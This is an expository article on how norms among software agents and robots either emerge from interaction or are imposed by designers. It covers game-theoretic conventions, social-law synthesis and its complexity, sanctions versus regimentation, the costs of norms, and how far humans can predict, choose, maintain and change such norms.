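# Emergent and designer-imposed norms in multi-agent systems, and what they mean for human control

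## What is a shared norm, and what makes it emergent or imposed?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Each agent chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include trading algorithms on a stock exchange, robots in a warehouse, and language-model agents (agents whose choices come from a large language model) that buy and sell for different users. The designer is the person or organisation that builds the system or sets its rules.

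Agents that repeatedly face the same situation often come to handle it in the same way, and that shared way is, loosely speaking, a norm. A norm is imposed if a designer chooses it and gives it to the agents, and emergent if the agents arrive at it by interacting with one another, without anyone choosing it for the group. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes the same split in research on norms. One strand studies explicit rules and the authorities and sanctions (rewards or penalties for conduct) that back them, while the other studies regularities that grow out of repeated local interaction without explicit rules.

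How much a norm has to do depends partly on whose goals the agents pursue. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents that share a goal with agents that have their own. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together have different jobs but a single goal. A profit-seeking agent in a market has its own goal, and may ignore or even undermine what the market's operator wants. Agents that share a goal may still get in each other's way, while those with separate goals may also have reasons to exploit each other. Game theory has a separate model for each problem.

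### Coordination games and mixed-motive games

A game, in this sense, consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. For example, suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each can keep to its own right or its own left. They pass if both keep right or both keep left; otherwise they block each other.

| | Second robot keeps right | Second robot keeps left |
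|---|---|---|
| **First robot keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First robot keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the first robot's payoff, and the second is the other robot's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Convention* (2007) uses the same payoffs for two friends who want to meet for dinner and do not care which of two restaurants they meet at.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both robots keep right, either one that switches alone gets 0 instead of 1, so "both right" is an equilibrium, and so is "both left". This is a coordination game because the players want to match and can do so in more than one way. Here the payoffs favour neither way. Coordination can also involve some conflict. When a phone call drops, each caller would rather the other rang back and paid, but both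 would rather pay than not talk.

In a mixed-motive game, players can all gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to exploit the others. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006), two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Devices that share bandwidth in an ad hoc wireless network face a similar problem, because each does best by using the others' bandwidth and sharing none of its own.

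### Convention, social norm and law

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in 1969. He defined a convention as an arbitrary, self-sustaining solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms and expects the others to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and prefers full conformity so long as at most one person deviates. Lewis also requires a rival regularity that people would have preferred in the same way if it had been the established one, which makes the convention arbitrary.

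Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is a demanding requirement for a robot, and it may be too demanding for people as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics, including Tyler Burge, who argued that an isolated people who believed theirs was the only possible language would still speak it by convention. For software, the usable definition is a weaker one, in which a convention is a stable shared pattern that each agent follows because the others do.

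A convention needs no enforcement, because whoever breaks it mostly hurts themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a person can gain by not cooperating, and Bicchieri defines social norms as rules for mixed-motive situations like this one. On her definition, such a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know it and prefer to follow it as long as they hold two beliefs. The first is that enough others follow the rule. The second is that enough others expect them to follow it (and may be ready to punish them if they do not).

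When the beliefs are in place, a player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. With those rankings there are two equilibria, all cooperate or all defect, so the norm has turned a mixed-motive game into a coordination game. It remains one only as long as the expectations last. The entry *Social Norms* (2011), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a hypothetical honest town where a large band of thieves settles. After a while nobody expects honesty, and the residents lose their own reason to be honest.

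If norms are defined by beliefs, a norm can exist even when nobody is seen to follow it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied when they were close to starvation. They mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help, which they would then have had to repay. The norm of reciprocity shaped their conduct, but someone counting reciprocal acts would have missed it.

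In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod defined a norm by behaviour instead. On his definition, a norm is stronger the more regularly people follow a pattern of conduct and the more often they punish anyone they catch departing from it. Haynes, Luck and colleagues (2017) point out in *Engineering the emergence of norms* that this makes a norm a matter of degree, which allowed Axelrod to track norms as they grew and decayed. The definition also suits software, because researchers can log what agents do and how they react, whereas it is much less clear what would count as a language model "expecting" something. The definition has known weaknesses, since some norms carry no sanctions and people often comply when nobody could catch them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers also cannot tell from the moves alone whether a defection is a betrayal or a punishment for an earlier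 one.

Both definitions treat a social norm as a pattern that members of a group uphold by how they react to conformity and violation, and that is enough for most purposes. A law differs in that an authority writes it down, announces it, and usually enforces it through officials. Designers have borrowed this idea in the theory of social laws, which treats an imposed norm as a set of restrictions on what agents may do. But an authority's rule does not automatically replace what the group already does. Haynes and colleagues recount that when army officers held duelling to be a duty of honour, many broke the law against it to keep the norm.

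Researchers use the terms inconsistently. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure* treats "convention" and "social norm" as interchangeable, and Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, count any behaviour that is common in a society as a norm. This matters for applying results, because agents that quickly agree on a side of the corridor in a simulation may still free-ride on each other's bandwidth.

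### How many agents make a norm?

Studies differ on how many agents must follow a norm before it counts as having emerged. Morris-Martin and colleagues found that most of the simulations they reviewed used a threshold of 90 per cent adoption and a few used 100 per cent, while one required only that a norm have more followers than any rival. An earlier survey, by Savarimuthu and Cranefield in 2011, found thresholds from 35 to 100 per cent. If 60 of 100 robots in a corridor keep right and 40 keep left, no norm has emerged under a 90 per cent threshold, but two contradictory norms have emerged under a 35 per cent threshold.

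Simple arithmetic shows how much the choice matters. If a share *p* of a large population keeps right, the rest keep left, and robots meet at random, then they block each other in a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) of meetings. At 90 per cent adoption that is 18 per cent of meetings, which a hospital would probably not tolerate. With 35 per cent on one side and 65 on the other, it is about 46 per cent, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected if every robot chose its side at random.

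Thresholds also distort comparisons of speed. A study that requires 90 per cent of agents to adopt a norm will report faster emergence than one that requires all of them to, and full adoption may never happen. Small clusters of agents that deal mainly with each other can hold on to a minority norm, a "sub-convention", for an entire simulation. In one study that Morris-Martin and colleagues discuss, the network consisted of tight communities with few links between them. The communities settled on different norms, so the population as a whole never shared one. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the group is defined as each community or the whole population.

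Researchers also have no agreed standard for how long a norm must last. Most studies record emergence as soon as the population crosses the threshold, so a group that switches to another norm soon afterwards may still count as a success. Two papers that report that "a norm emerged" may therefore describe quite different outcomes, and a reader needs to know the threshold, the population it was measured over and roughly how long the norm lasted.

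### Three tests for a norm

Counting how many agents agree does not explain why they do. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a definition that addresses the reason for agreement without assuming that machines have anything like human psychology. It comes with three tests that anyone can apply if they can rerun a system and tamper with it.

The opening test is for regularity: does variation in the behaviour shrink across the population? If not, there is nothing to explain.

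A norm must also be socially maintained. To test for this, the experimenter removes the means by which agents affect one another's stakes and watches whether the regularity disappears. Anagnou and Salge use "stake" for anything that an agent acts as if it cares about, such as a score, a resource or its standing in a group. Animals in a dry landscape all drink at the same water source, but they would do so whatever the other animals thought of it, because the environment fixes the behaviour. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding. The same applies to agents that each learn, separately, the best response to fixed surroundings. A pattern that outlives its enforcement still counts, however, if the same community used to enforce it, as when people go on obeying a rule they have internalised.

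The last test, for multiple equilibria, is whether the system settles on different behaviour when it is run many times under similar conditions. This is meant to separate norms from the results of competition. Anagnou and Salge give the example of high-frequency trading, where firms compete to react to price changes before their rivals do. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The pressure is entirely social, since no firm would pay for speed without competitors. Yet every such market ends up as fast as technology allows, because a market of slow firms would last only until one sped up. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding.

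In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and punished any undercutting with a temporary price war. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. Unlike the trading firms, these algorithms could sanction each other, and they had many stable outcomes instead of one.

Real cases often mix the two. Where harvests can fail, sharing the crop lets landowner and labourer share the risk, so the environment partly explains why sharecropping is common, but not how the crop is divided. In data from more than 300 Indian villages, nearly everyone within a village used the same terms, while the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The environment narrowed the options, and local norms determined which terms each village used.

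This suggests that the multiple-equilibria test is blunter than it needs to be. If 999 runs in 1,000 end with robots on the right, the outcome is strictly speaking one of several, but nobody would call it open. Some philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which depends on how likely each outcome was to arise. An experimenter who reports the whole spread of outcomes says more than one who reports a pass. (Anagnou and Salge also complain that experimenters usually hand language models their stakes, but that is an objection to particular experiments and leaves the tests standing.)

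The tests cover conventions as well as social norms. Robots affect each other's stakes by getting in the way, and if they could pass through one another, they would have no reason to keep right. But the tests exclude some imposed norms. If every robot's software steers it to the right, the robots will keep right even when they cannot affect each other, and every run will end the same way. Bench-Capon and Modgil, whom Morris-Martin and colleagues cite, would also exclude such cases, arguing that a system whose agents cannot disobey does not operate through norms. It seems more convenient to count a norm that a designer builds in as a norm of the group, and to ask how much of it the designer fixed.

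### From imposed to emergent: four corridors

A norm is rarely entirely emergent or entirely imposed. In the corridor example, four designers could all want the robots to pass without trouble but differ greatly in how much they leave to the robots.

One designer programs every robot to keep right, and the software permits nothing else. This is regimentation, which makes violations impossible instead of forbidding and punishing them.

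Another designer penalises robots for passing on the wrong side. The robots can still go left, and sometimes do during training, but they earn less reward when they do. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system for a vehicle that had to move among pedestrians at walking pace. The system was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to collect more reward, and it received a small penalty whenever another agent was on the wrong side during an encounter. The penalty could be rough because it only had to break the tie between left and right, and the robots learned when to turn and how sharply. They passed on the right in every validation case after fewer than 700 rounds of training. With a penalty zone 30 per cent smaller, this took 1,250 rounds, while much larger zones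 could make training unstable. From the same starting point, a mirrored penalty produced robots that kept left.

A third designer rewards robots for reaching their destinations quickly and penalises collisions, but doesn't specify a side for passing. Chen and colleagues' earlier system worked this way, and a convention still appeared. Two identical robots that had to swap places passed on the right, even when the researchers shifted their starting positions slightly. With a larger shift, they took whichever side was shorter. Two robots of different sizes and speeds, however, passed on the left. Chen and colleagues wrote that such behaviour "cannot be controlled", because it depended largely on the network's initial values and on which training cases happened to come up. Calling this emergence needs a caveat, because all the simulated robots ran the same learned policy. The convention formed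 while one program was learning to deal with copies of itself, and robots from different makers might not have found it so easily.

The last designer sets no rule. Each robot has its own errand and perhaps its own owner, and nobody rewards it for keeping clear of the others. If a blockage delays both robots, the payoff table above still applies, and a convention of keeping to one side may still emerge. If a heavy robot can shove a light one aside without any loss to itself, this is no longer a coordination game, and the robots may not develop a norm that the light robot's owner or the building's owner would welcome.

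This scale is still a simplification, because choosing a norm is separate from enforcing it. Haynes and colleagues distinguish an agent's power to choose its norms, which they call norm-adoption autonomy, from its power to break them. Agents that one organisation builds for a task may have no say over their norms but still be able to violate them. In one ocean-research network, the agents can observe one another, but a central body enforces the rules, such as a ban on publishing shared data without the owner's permission. Contributors to open-source software, by contrast, develop their own norms. One is that submitted code must compile, which may be enforced by an automatic warning or by annoyed colleagues. A norm can also move along the scale over time, as when a group's habit becomes a written rule.

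### Four questions about control

Controllability is the extent to which people can predict which norm a group of agents will follow, choose which of the possible norms it will be, maintain it against violation and drift, and replace it once it stops serving its purpose. Knowing where a norm sits on the scale from emergent to imposed is not enough to tell how much control people have over it.

Most of these questions have a precedent in legal philosophy. H. L. A. Hart argued that a society with only unwritten norms has three defects, which Haynes and colleagues apply to software. Members are uncertain what the norms are, which bears on foresight. Nobody can deliberately alter the norms, which bears on change. Enforcement is haphazard, which bears on keeping them. Hart's remedy was to add rules for identifying which norms count as law, how they may be changed, and who judges violations. Choice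 needs its own question for artificial agents because they have a designer who could have picked the norm before the group existed.

The hard-coded corridor does well on the first three questions. Its designer knows which side the robots keep to, chose that side, and need not fear violations. Changing the rule is harder. Morris-Martin and colleagues note that when circumstances shift, designers who fixed the norms at the outset have to redesign all the agents, and some organisations cannot stop work while that happens. If only half the robots in the corridor had been updated, they would block each other in half of their meetings, which would be worse than either rule.

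A designer who only penalises collisions does not choose which side the robots keep to. The designer can predict little about their behaviour before training and only some of it afterwards, since a test with two identical robots would not have revealed what unequal ones do. Any robot that deviates alone gets stuck, so the norm may take no effort to maintain but is hard to change.

A high score on one question does not imply a high score on the next. The trading race is not a norm by Anagnou and Salge's tests, but it shows how much the answers can differ. Anyone can foresee that the firms will get faster, but no firm can choose otherwise. According to the economic analysis that Anagnou and Salge cite, a different market design would end the race, one in which the exchange collects orders and settles them together in frequent batches.

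## How does a designer impose a norm, and what does it cost?

The standard theory of imposed norms is the theory of social laws. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, then at Stanford University, set it out first in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and more fully in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995).

They had in mind a planned project at Stanford to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. A single programmer could hardly write the software for all of them, and would have to revise it whenever a robot joined or left. But if everyone programmed freely, robots whose paths crossed would have to negotiate or appeal to a central controller, perhaps at every step. A rule such as "keep to the right of the path" takes away a few of each programmer's options but prevents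 all head-on collisions without any negotiation.

### What makes a law useful

In the model of Shoham and Tennenholtz, each agent is always in one of a finite number of states, such as a position on a map, and all agents act at the same time. A social law is a list of actions, each paired with a condition. An agent may not take a listed action in any state that meets the paired condition.

An agent cannot fully predict the result of an action, because it depends on what other agents do. A car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or hit another car. The model therefore gives a set of possible next states for each state, action and law. A stricter law can shrink this set. For example, if traffic rules keep other cars out of the junction, the only possible result is a completed turn. But a stricter law also leaves the agent with fewer actions to choose from.

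The designer marks some states as focal, meaning that agents should be able to travel between them. A plan assigns an action to every state, and it is legal if it never picks an action the law forbids. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that takes it from one to the other, whatever legal actions the other agents take.

A useful law must let agents reach their goals as well as keep them safe. Forbidding all movement would prevent every collision, but no robot would get anywhere. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, describe a less obvious failure. If a law lets a car enter a junction only when the crossing road is free, two cars that arrive together on different roads may wait for each other forever. Tightening a law can therefore make it useful by preventing interference, but it can also rule out moves that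 the agents need and make the law useless.

### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz tried the idea on an *n* by *n* grid of cells, which could represent warehouse aisles. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. A move normally takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes *c* units of each, where *c* is greater than 1.

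If the robots cannot sense one another, a very rigid law still works. All robots move constantly, at the same speed, along a single closed route through every cell, so none catches up with another. This leaves the individual programmer nothing to decide, and reaching a goal takes, at worst, a number of steps proportional to *n*². On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a robot whose goal is the cell just behind it needs 9,999 steps.

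Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can do much better. Under their law, one-way streets divide the grid into blocks of 2*m* by 2*m* cells, where *m* is the number of robots. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before entering the block that contains its goal.

Within a block, robots may head for any cell, so one-way streets don't help. Each robot goes to the end of the block's lowest inner row, waits there if it has not already done so, and then travels to a common exit point in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps. It may take any route that avoids the lanes reserved for entering and leaving. Since 4*m* − 2 is the shortest distance, every step brings the robot one cell closer to the exit. A robot that set out earlier is always closer than one that set out later, so the two can never be in the same cell, even if their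 routes cross.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law prevents all collisions. They also proved that if *m* grows no faster than the square root of *n*, a trip that would take a robot *t* steps alone takes at most *t* + 2*n* units of time, plus a term that grows more slowly than *n*. A trip of *n* steps therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would alone. Long trips use almost no extra energy, because a waiting robot can switch off its engine. These results apply to large grids, and the leftover term could add substantially to travel time on a small one.

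Much of the delay comes from the deliberate wait inside the block, which keeps robots from having to stop and restart repeatedly. If robots can restart easily, the designer can drop the wait, and a trip takes about *ct* units of time, or 1.5*t* if *c* is 1.5. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots that accelerate easily might be more useful than a sophisticated communication scheme.

When the number of robots grows in proportion to *n*, another law applies the equal-distance trick to the whole grid. Each robot takes any shortest route from near the bottom right corner to the top left corner, then returns along the top and right edges. Shoham and Tennenholtz give a bound of 4*n* steps per goal, or 400 on the 100-by-100 grid. The robots need no sensors, but they must all start in the bottom row. A robot with several errands may need several laps, because it cannot turn back for a cell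 it has passed.

All these guarantees assume that every robot obeys. If a robot broke down on the winding route, the next one, which has no sensors, would run into it.

### Why useful laws are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote the traffic laws by hand. They also proved that finding a useful law from a description of the agents and their focal states is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but no known method finds a solution quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. If a law can allow or forbid each of five actions in each of ten states, there are 2⁵⁰ candidate laws, or about a quadrillion.

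The proof shows that a fast method for finding laws would also solve 3-SAT, a famously hard logic puzzle. The puzzle consists of a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not-*z*". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. Shoham and Tennenholtz turn each list into an agent that has to pass through a row of states, one for each clause. To get past the clause above, the agent must take the action for *x*, for *y* or for not-*z*. Each action works only if the law forbids the opposite action, so the action for *x* works only if the action for not-*x* is forbidden. A law that gets the agent to the end of the row therefore fixes each letter the agent uses as either true or false, and those values make every clause true.

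NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a law can be easier to find in practice. A designer also needs to find one only once, before the system runs, as long as the system stays the same. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz consider guessing a law and then checking it a suitable method. Designers often have good guesses. For example, they can see that keeping right prevents head-on collisions without simulating every driver's route.

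Some systems are easier. One set of conditions begins by limiting how many transitions can change any given state to a number that grows only with the logarithm of *n*, where *n* now stands for the number of states. That alone does not help. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, if three more conditions hold:

- The number of focal states stays below a fixed limit.
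- Between any two focal states, some legal plan always passes through the same sequence of states.
- Such plans are very short, with a length on the order of log *n* / log log *n*, which is about five for a million states.

If any of the three conditions fails, the problem is NP-complete again. These conditions are severe, and a warehouse robot that crosses hundreds of cells would violate the last one.

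A more natural way to make the problem easier is to assume that agents are modular, with states made up of separate components. A robot's state, for example, may consist of its location, its orientation and the position of its arm. Twenty such components with two settings each give more than a million combined states, but a computer can find a useful law in polynomial time if only a few laws affect each component. That condition seems plausible for many machines, because a traffic law affects where a robot is, while a law about closing windows does not.

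Richer laws can be harder to find, though not always. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, showed that finding a law remains NP-complete when its conditions may refer to what groups of agents are able to bring about. The problem gets harder when the law may change with circumstances. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, give a simple case that needs such a law. A producer makes one item at a time, and two consumers want it. When both are waiting, a fixed law can forbid serving one of them, who then never gets anything, or leave the choice to the producer, who may always serve the same one. A law that depends on whose turn it is solves the problem. But finding such laws is EXPTIME-complete, so no method can do it in polynomial time in every case.

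### Laws that leave the most freedom

A system may have many useful laws, so the designer needs another criterion for choosing among them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proposed choosing a *minimal* law, a useful law that would stop being useful if the designer removed any of its restrictions. They argue that a minimal law gives agents the most room to adapt if their goals or abilities change, and that it may be easier to enforce because it restricts them less.

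Their example is a circular track with stations, where robots move one station at a time in either direction. Each robot can see two stations ahead and two behind. A law that makes every robot move clockwise at every step is useful but leaves the robots no choice. The minimal law has two restrictions. A robot may not stand still if the station directly behind it is occupied, and it may move backwards only if the two stations behind it are free. Moving clockwise is always legal, so every robot can still reach every station. If the designer relaxed either restriction without adding another, two robots could end up at the same station.

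A designer who wants a minimal law may still have to choose among several. In the corridor, "never keep left" and "never keep right" are opposites, yet both are minimal, because allowing the forbidden side as well would bring back the collisions. Minimal laws are also hard to compute. Given a useful law, even deciding whether the designer can safely lift a single prohibition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. There is an efficient method for the special case in which each agent has a fixed plan to carry out. It goes through the states an agent could reach and forbids only the actions that would disrupt another agent's plan.

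Agents that are given more freedom also need more equipment. A robot that always moves clockwise needs no sensors, whereas one that follows the minimal law must see what is behind it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore propose simplicity as another criterion: a simpler law requires agents to tell fewer situations apart. On a two-lane country road, drivers may overtake when nothing is coming. At night, with poor headlamps, it may be safer to forbid overtaking, which restricts drivers more but doesn't require them to see whether anything is coming.

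### Preventing violations or punishing them

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that agents obey. A designer who cannot assume this can either make violations impossible (regimentation) or leave them possible and attach sanctions. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, compare closing a road with fining the cars that drive on it.

The two methods need different kinds of control. Closing a road requires a barrier but no record of who drove where. Regimentation in software may require the system to check each action before it takes effect. A trading platform can do this for orders, but not for what traders say to each other elsewhere. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. A fine can follow the action, but someone has to detect the violation,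 identify the violator and be able to take something it values.

How well a fine deters violations depends largely on how often they are detected. In Dell'Anna and colleagues' simulated ring road, the fine for exceeding 50 km/h is €100. If the monitor caught only one speeding car in ten, the expected fine would be €10, and a car whose owner valued the time saved at €15 would speed. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) avoids this problem by assuming a perfect monitor for each norm, but few real systems have one.

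The monitor may be part of the infrastructure, or the agents may watch one another. Agent monitoring needs no central authority, but it depends on other programmers building monitoring into their agents. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes a way to give agents an incentive to monitor, based on systems in which participants pay each other in an artificial currency. When violations are accidental and bring no gain, the mechanism achieves perfect enforcement. When agents gain by violating the norm, it can make violations as rare as the designer likes but cannot eliminate them. If nobody violated the norm, agents would have no incentive to monitor, and once they stopped monitoring, they could gain by violating it again. In simulations, the results held for systems with as few as 1,000 agents.

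Sanctions let an agent choose whether to obey a norm, while regimentation makes violation impossible. A large enough fine can also remove the choice in practice. Dell'Anna and colleagues model each agent as having a maximum it will pay for what it wants. If that maximum is €80, a fine of €100 that is sure to be imposed stops the agent as effectively as regimentation would, but an agent whose maximum is well above €100 can treat the same fine as a fee.

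The freedom to disobey can also be useful to the designer. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi that breaks the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency. A built-in speed cap would prevent this, whereas an authority that issues fines can waive the fine. In another example, a robot guide dog refuses the command to go forward because a car is running a red light.

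Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the authority treat violations differently depending on the agent's reasons. It would punish plain violations, waive the penalty for justified exceptions, and punish open protest against a bad rule while logging it as a signal that the rule may need reform. Making violations impossible would remove that signal. The proposal is so far purely conceptual, and it depends on agents giving honest reasons, even though an agent facing a fine has a motive to falsely claim an emergency.

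### Who pays for a law?

The original theory assigns no cost to a law once someone has found it. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025) drops this assumption and distinguishes two kinds of cost. The operator pays to enforce a norm, for example by installing ticket barriers, and controlling access may cost more at an open-air concert than at a metro station. Agents also bear a cost when a norm makes them give up things they want. A smoking ban, for example, has a high cost for smokers but none for non-smokers. If the cost to agents is too high, they may leave the system.

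Counting restrictions, as minimality roughly does, can therefore give a misleading picture of a norm's cost. In one of Alechina and colleagues' examples, an ambulance and a car meet at a crossing. Stopping the ambulance costs 100, and stopping the car costs 1. A norm that alternates between stopping the ambulance and stopping the car forbids only one action at each step, but its average cost is 50.5.

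The result also depends on how the designer measures cost. A short pandemic lockdown is very costly on each day it lasts but may cost little on average over the years. Alechina and colleagues show that finding a norm is no harder with a cap on the cost of any single step than without one, though even without a cap it can take exponential time or longer. If the designer instead tries to minimise the average cost, a best norm may not exist.

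The crossing shows why. Suppose the car must also get a turn from time to time, and the norm has to stop the ambulance for one step each time. If the car gets one turn in every *k* steps, the average cost is 1 + 99/*k*, which is 10.9 for *k* = 10 and 1.99 for *k* = 100. Making the car wait longer always lowers the average, so no fixed schedule has the lowest average cost. Alechina and colleagues prove that for some objectives a designer can still find a norm that comes as close to the minimum as desired. But the car's owner might reasonably object to a norm chosen this way.

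So far, the designer is supposed to know what a restriction costs each agent. When agents belong to different owners, only they may know, and they have a reason to exaggerate if they expect compensation. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, treat the designer as a buyer who purchases restrictions from the agents in an auction. If the designer knew the costs, the profit from a law would be

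profit = value of the law − Σ *cᵢrᵢ*

where *rᵢ* is the number of actions that the law takes away from agent *i*, and *cᵢ* is what each of them costs that agent.

When only the agents know their own costs, the designer has to pay extra to get them to report those costs honestly. Suppose one of two robots must give way, and doing so would cost the first robot 2 and the second 5. In a simple auction, the designer picks the robot with the lower bid and pays it the other's bid. Neither robot gains by lying, because its own bid affects whether it is picked but not how much it is paid. With honest bids, the designer pays the first robot 5, which is 3 more than its cost.

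Wu and colleagues handle the more complicated case in which the designer may buy several restrictions from each agent, and their auction maximises the designer's expected profit while giving agents no reason to lie or to stay out. It assumes that every restriction costs a given agent the same amount, and that everyone knows how likely different costs are. Neither is likely to hold exactly. Choosing the law is again a very hard problem in the worst case, but Wu and colleagues translate it into integer linear programming, a standard form of optimisation problem for which mature software exists. (Whether self-interested agents would obey a law without payment is a separate question.)

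### The case for explicit rules

Despite these costs, a designer has good reason not to leave norms to the agents, because Hart found three defects in societies with only unwritten norms. His remedies, as Haynes and colleagues describe them, are rules of recognition, change and adjudication.

Even members who know a norm may disagree about whether it covers a case or what punishment a violation deserves, which makes it hard for them to plan around each other's behaviour. For software, a rule of recognition could be a published list of norms that an agent reads when it joins. Without one, a newcomer has to learn the norms by watching and taking part. Huang and colleagues found that a designer can check in polynomial time whether a newcomer will eventually recognise the norms however it behaves. If that isn't guaranteed, deciding whether some way of behaving would let the newcomer recognise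 them is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

Social norms change slowly because they spread by diffuse pressure, and during a change people may not know whether others expect the old norm or the new one. In the corridor, a rule of change would let the building's owner announce that all robots will keep left from midnight, so they all switch at once.

A rule of adjudication appoints a judge who follows a set procedure, so enforcement no longer depends on whoever notices a violation and cares enough to react. Some software already combines several of these elements. Haynes and colleagues describe electronic contracts between agents, which specify expected behaviour and penalties. In one model, the contracts also specify who has the power to change the norms.

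Haynes and colleagues point out that a legal system can still be uncertain, static and inefficient if the rules that implement Hart's remedies are badly designed. The remedies also bring back the work of monitoring and judging.

### Unforeseen cases and unknown members

Explicit rules work best when the designer can anticipate the situations agents will face. In Dell'Anna and colleagues' ring road example, the city wants to prevent traffic jams, but how well a given speed limit and safety distance do this may depend on traffic density and whether something blocks a lane. They doubt that designers can specify in advance norms that will work in every context, and propose revising the fines while the system runs. Slavkovik and colleagues similarly argue that a complete set of constraints is feasible only in small, controlled environments.

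Some of the unforeseen behaviour is valuable. Haynes and colleagues note that agents may have to solve problems the designer did not anticipate, perhaps with abilities nobody had in mind when the system was built. Rigid control can prevent these solutions as well as the harm. A minimal law reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the law is minimal only relative to the goals the designer wrote down. If the designer forgot to include keeping a fire exit clear, a minimal law will leave robots free to block it.

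A more basic difficulty arises when a system includes agents that its designer did not build. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed, for convenience, that all agents have the same possible states and actions and are subject to the same law. An exchange that admits other firms' trading agents does not know how those agents work or what they will be able to do next year. It can block prohibited actions within its own systems and fine the violations it detects, but it cannot compute a law that is certain to be useful to agents it cannot describe.

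Shoham and Tennenholtz saw this limitation. They asked how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents, and whether agents whose makeup is unknown or changing could arrive at a law by trial and error. They had published their first experiments on such questions by 1992.

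## How do norms arise from interaction alone?

Agents can settle on a shared norm by trial and error, even if none of them knows what the rest of the group is doing. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, proved this for a very simple learning rule. They describe a factory whose robots must assemble new parts using one of two attachments, neither of which existed when the robots were built. Either attachment will do, but two robots that use different ones face a high cost when they join their parts. The designer could not have told the robots which attachment to use, but could have given them a general rule for learning from experience.

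### Learning from one's own payoffs

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, two randomly chosen agents play a game once at each step. An agent knows only its own past actions and the reward from each. The learning rule may not refer to particular agents or options by name, so "keep right" is not allowed. Under the rule they studied, *highest cumulative reward*, an agent switches to the other option if that option has earned a higher total reward than its current one over the period the agent remembers.

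Suppose two robots in a corridor each earn 1 point if they pass and lose 1 point if they block each other. One robot remembers eight meetings. It kept left in five of them, passing twice and getting stuck three times, for a total of −1. It kept right in the other three, passing twice and getting stuck once, for a total of 1. It will keep right next time because right has the higher total.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that if all agents follow this rule, the probability that they agree on one option comes as close to 1 as desired, given enough meetings. Once they all agree, they never leave the convention. The proof requires a penalty for failure. If a blocked robot scored zero instead of losing points, a robot that kept left among right-keepers would have a total of zero for both sides and would never switch.

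The same theorem covers a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 1 if both cooperate and loses 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 3 and its partner loses 3. Agents that follow the rule all end up cooperating, even though each could gain by defecting. Agents that defect together lose points, so they eventually try cooperating. Once everyone cooperates, cooperation is stable only because agents following the rule don't experiment while they keep earning 1. Cooperation also took so long to emerge in simulations that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered the rule useless for most practical purposes in this game.

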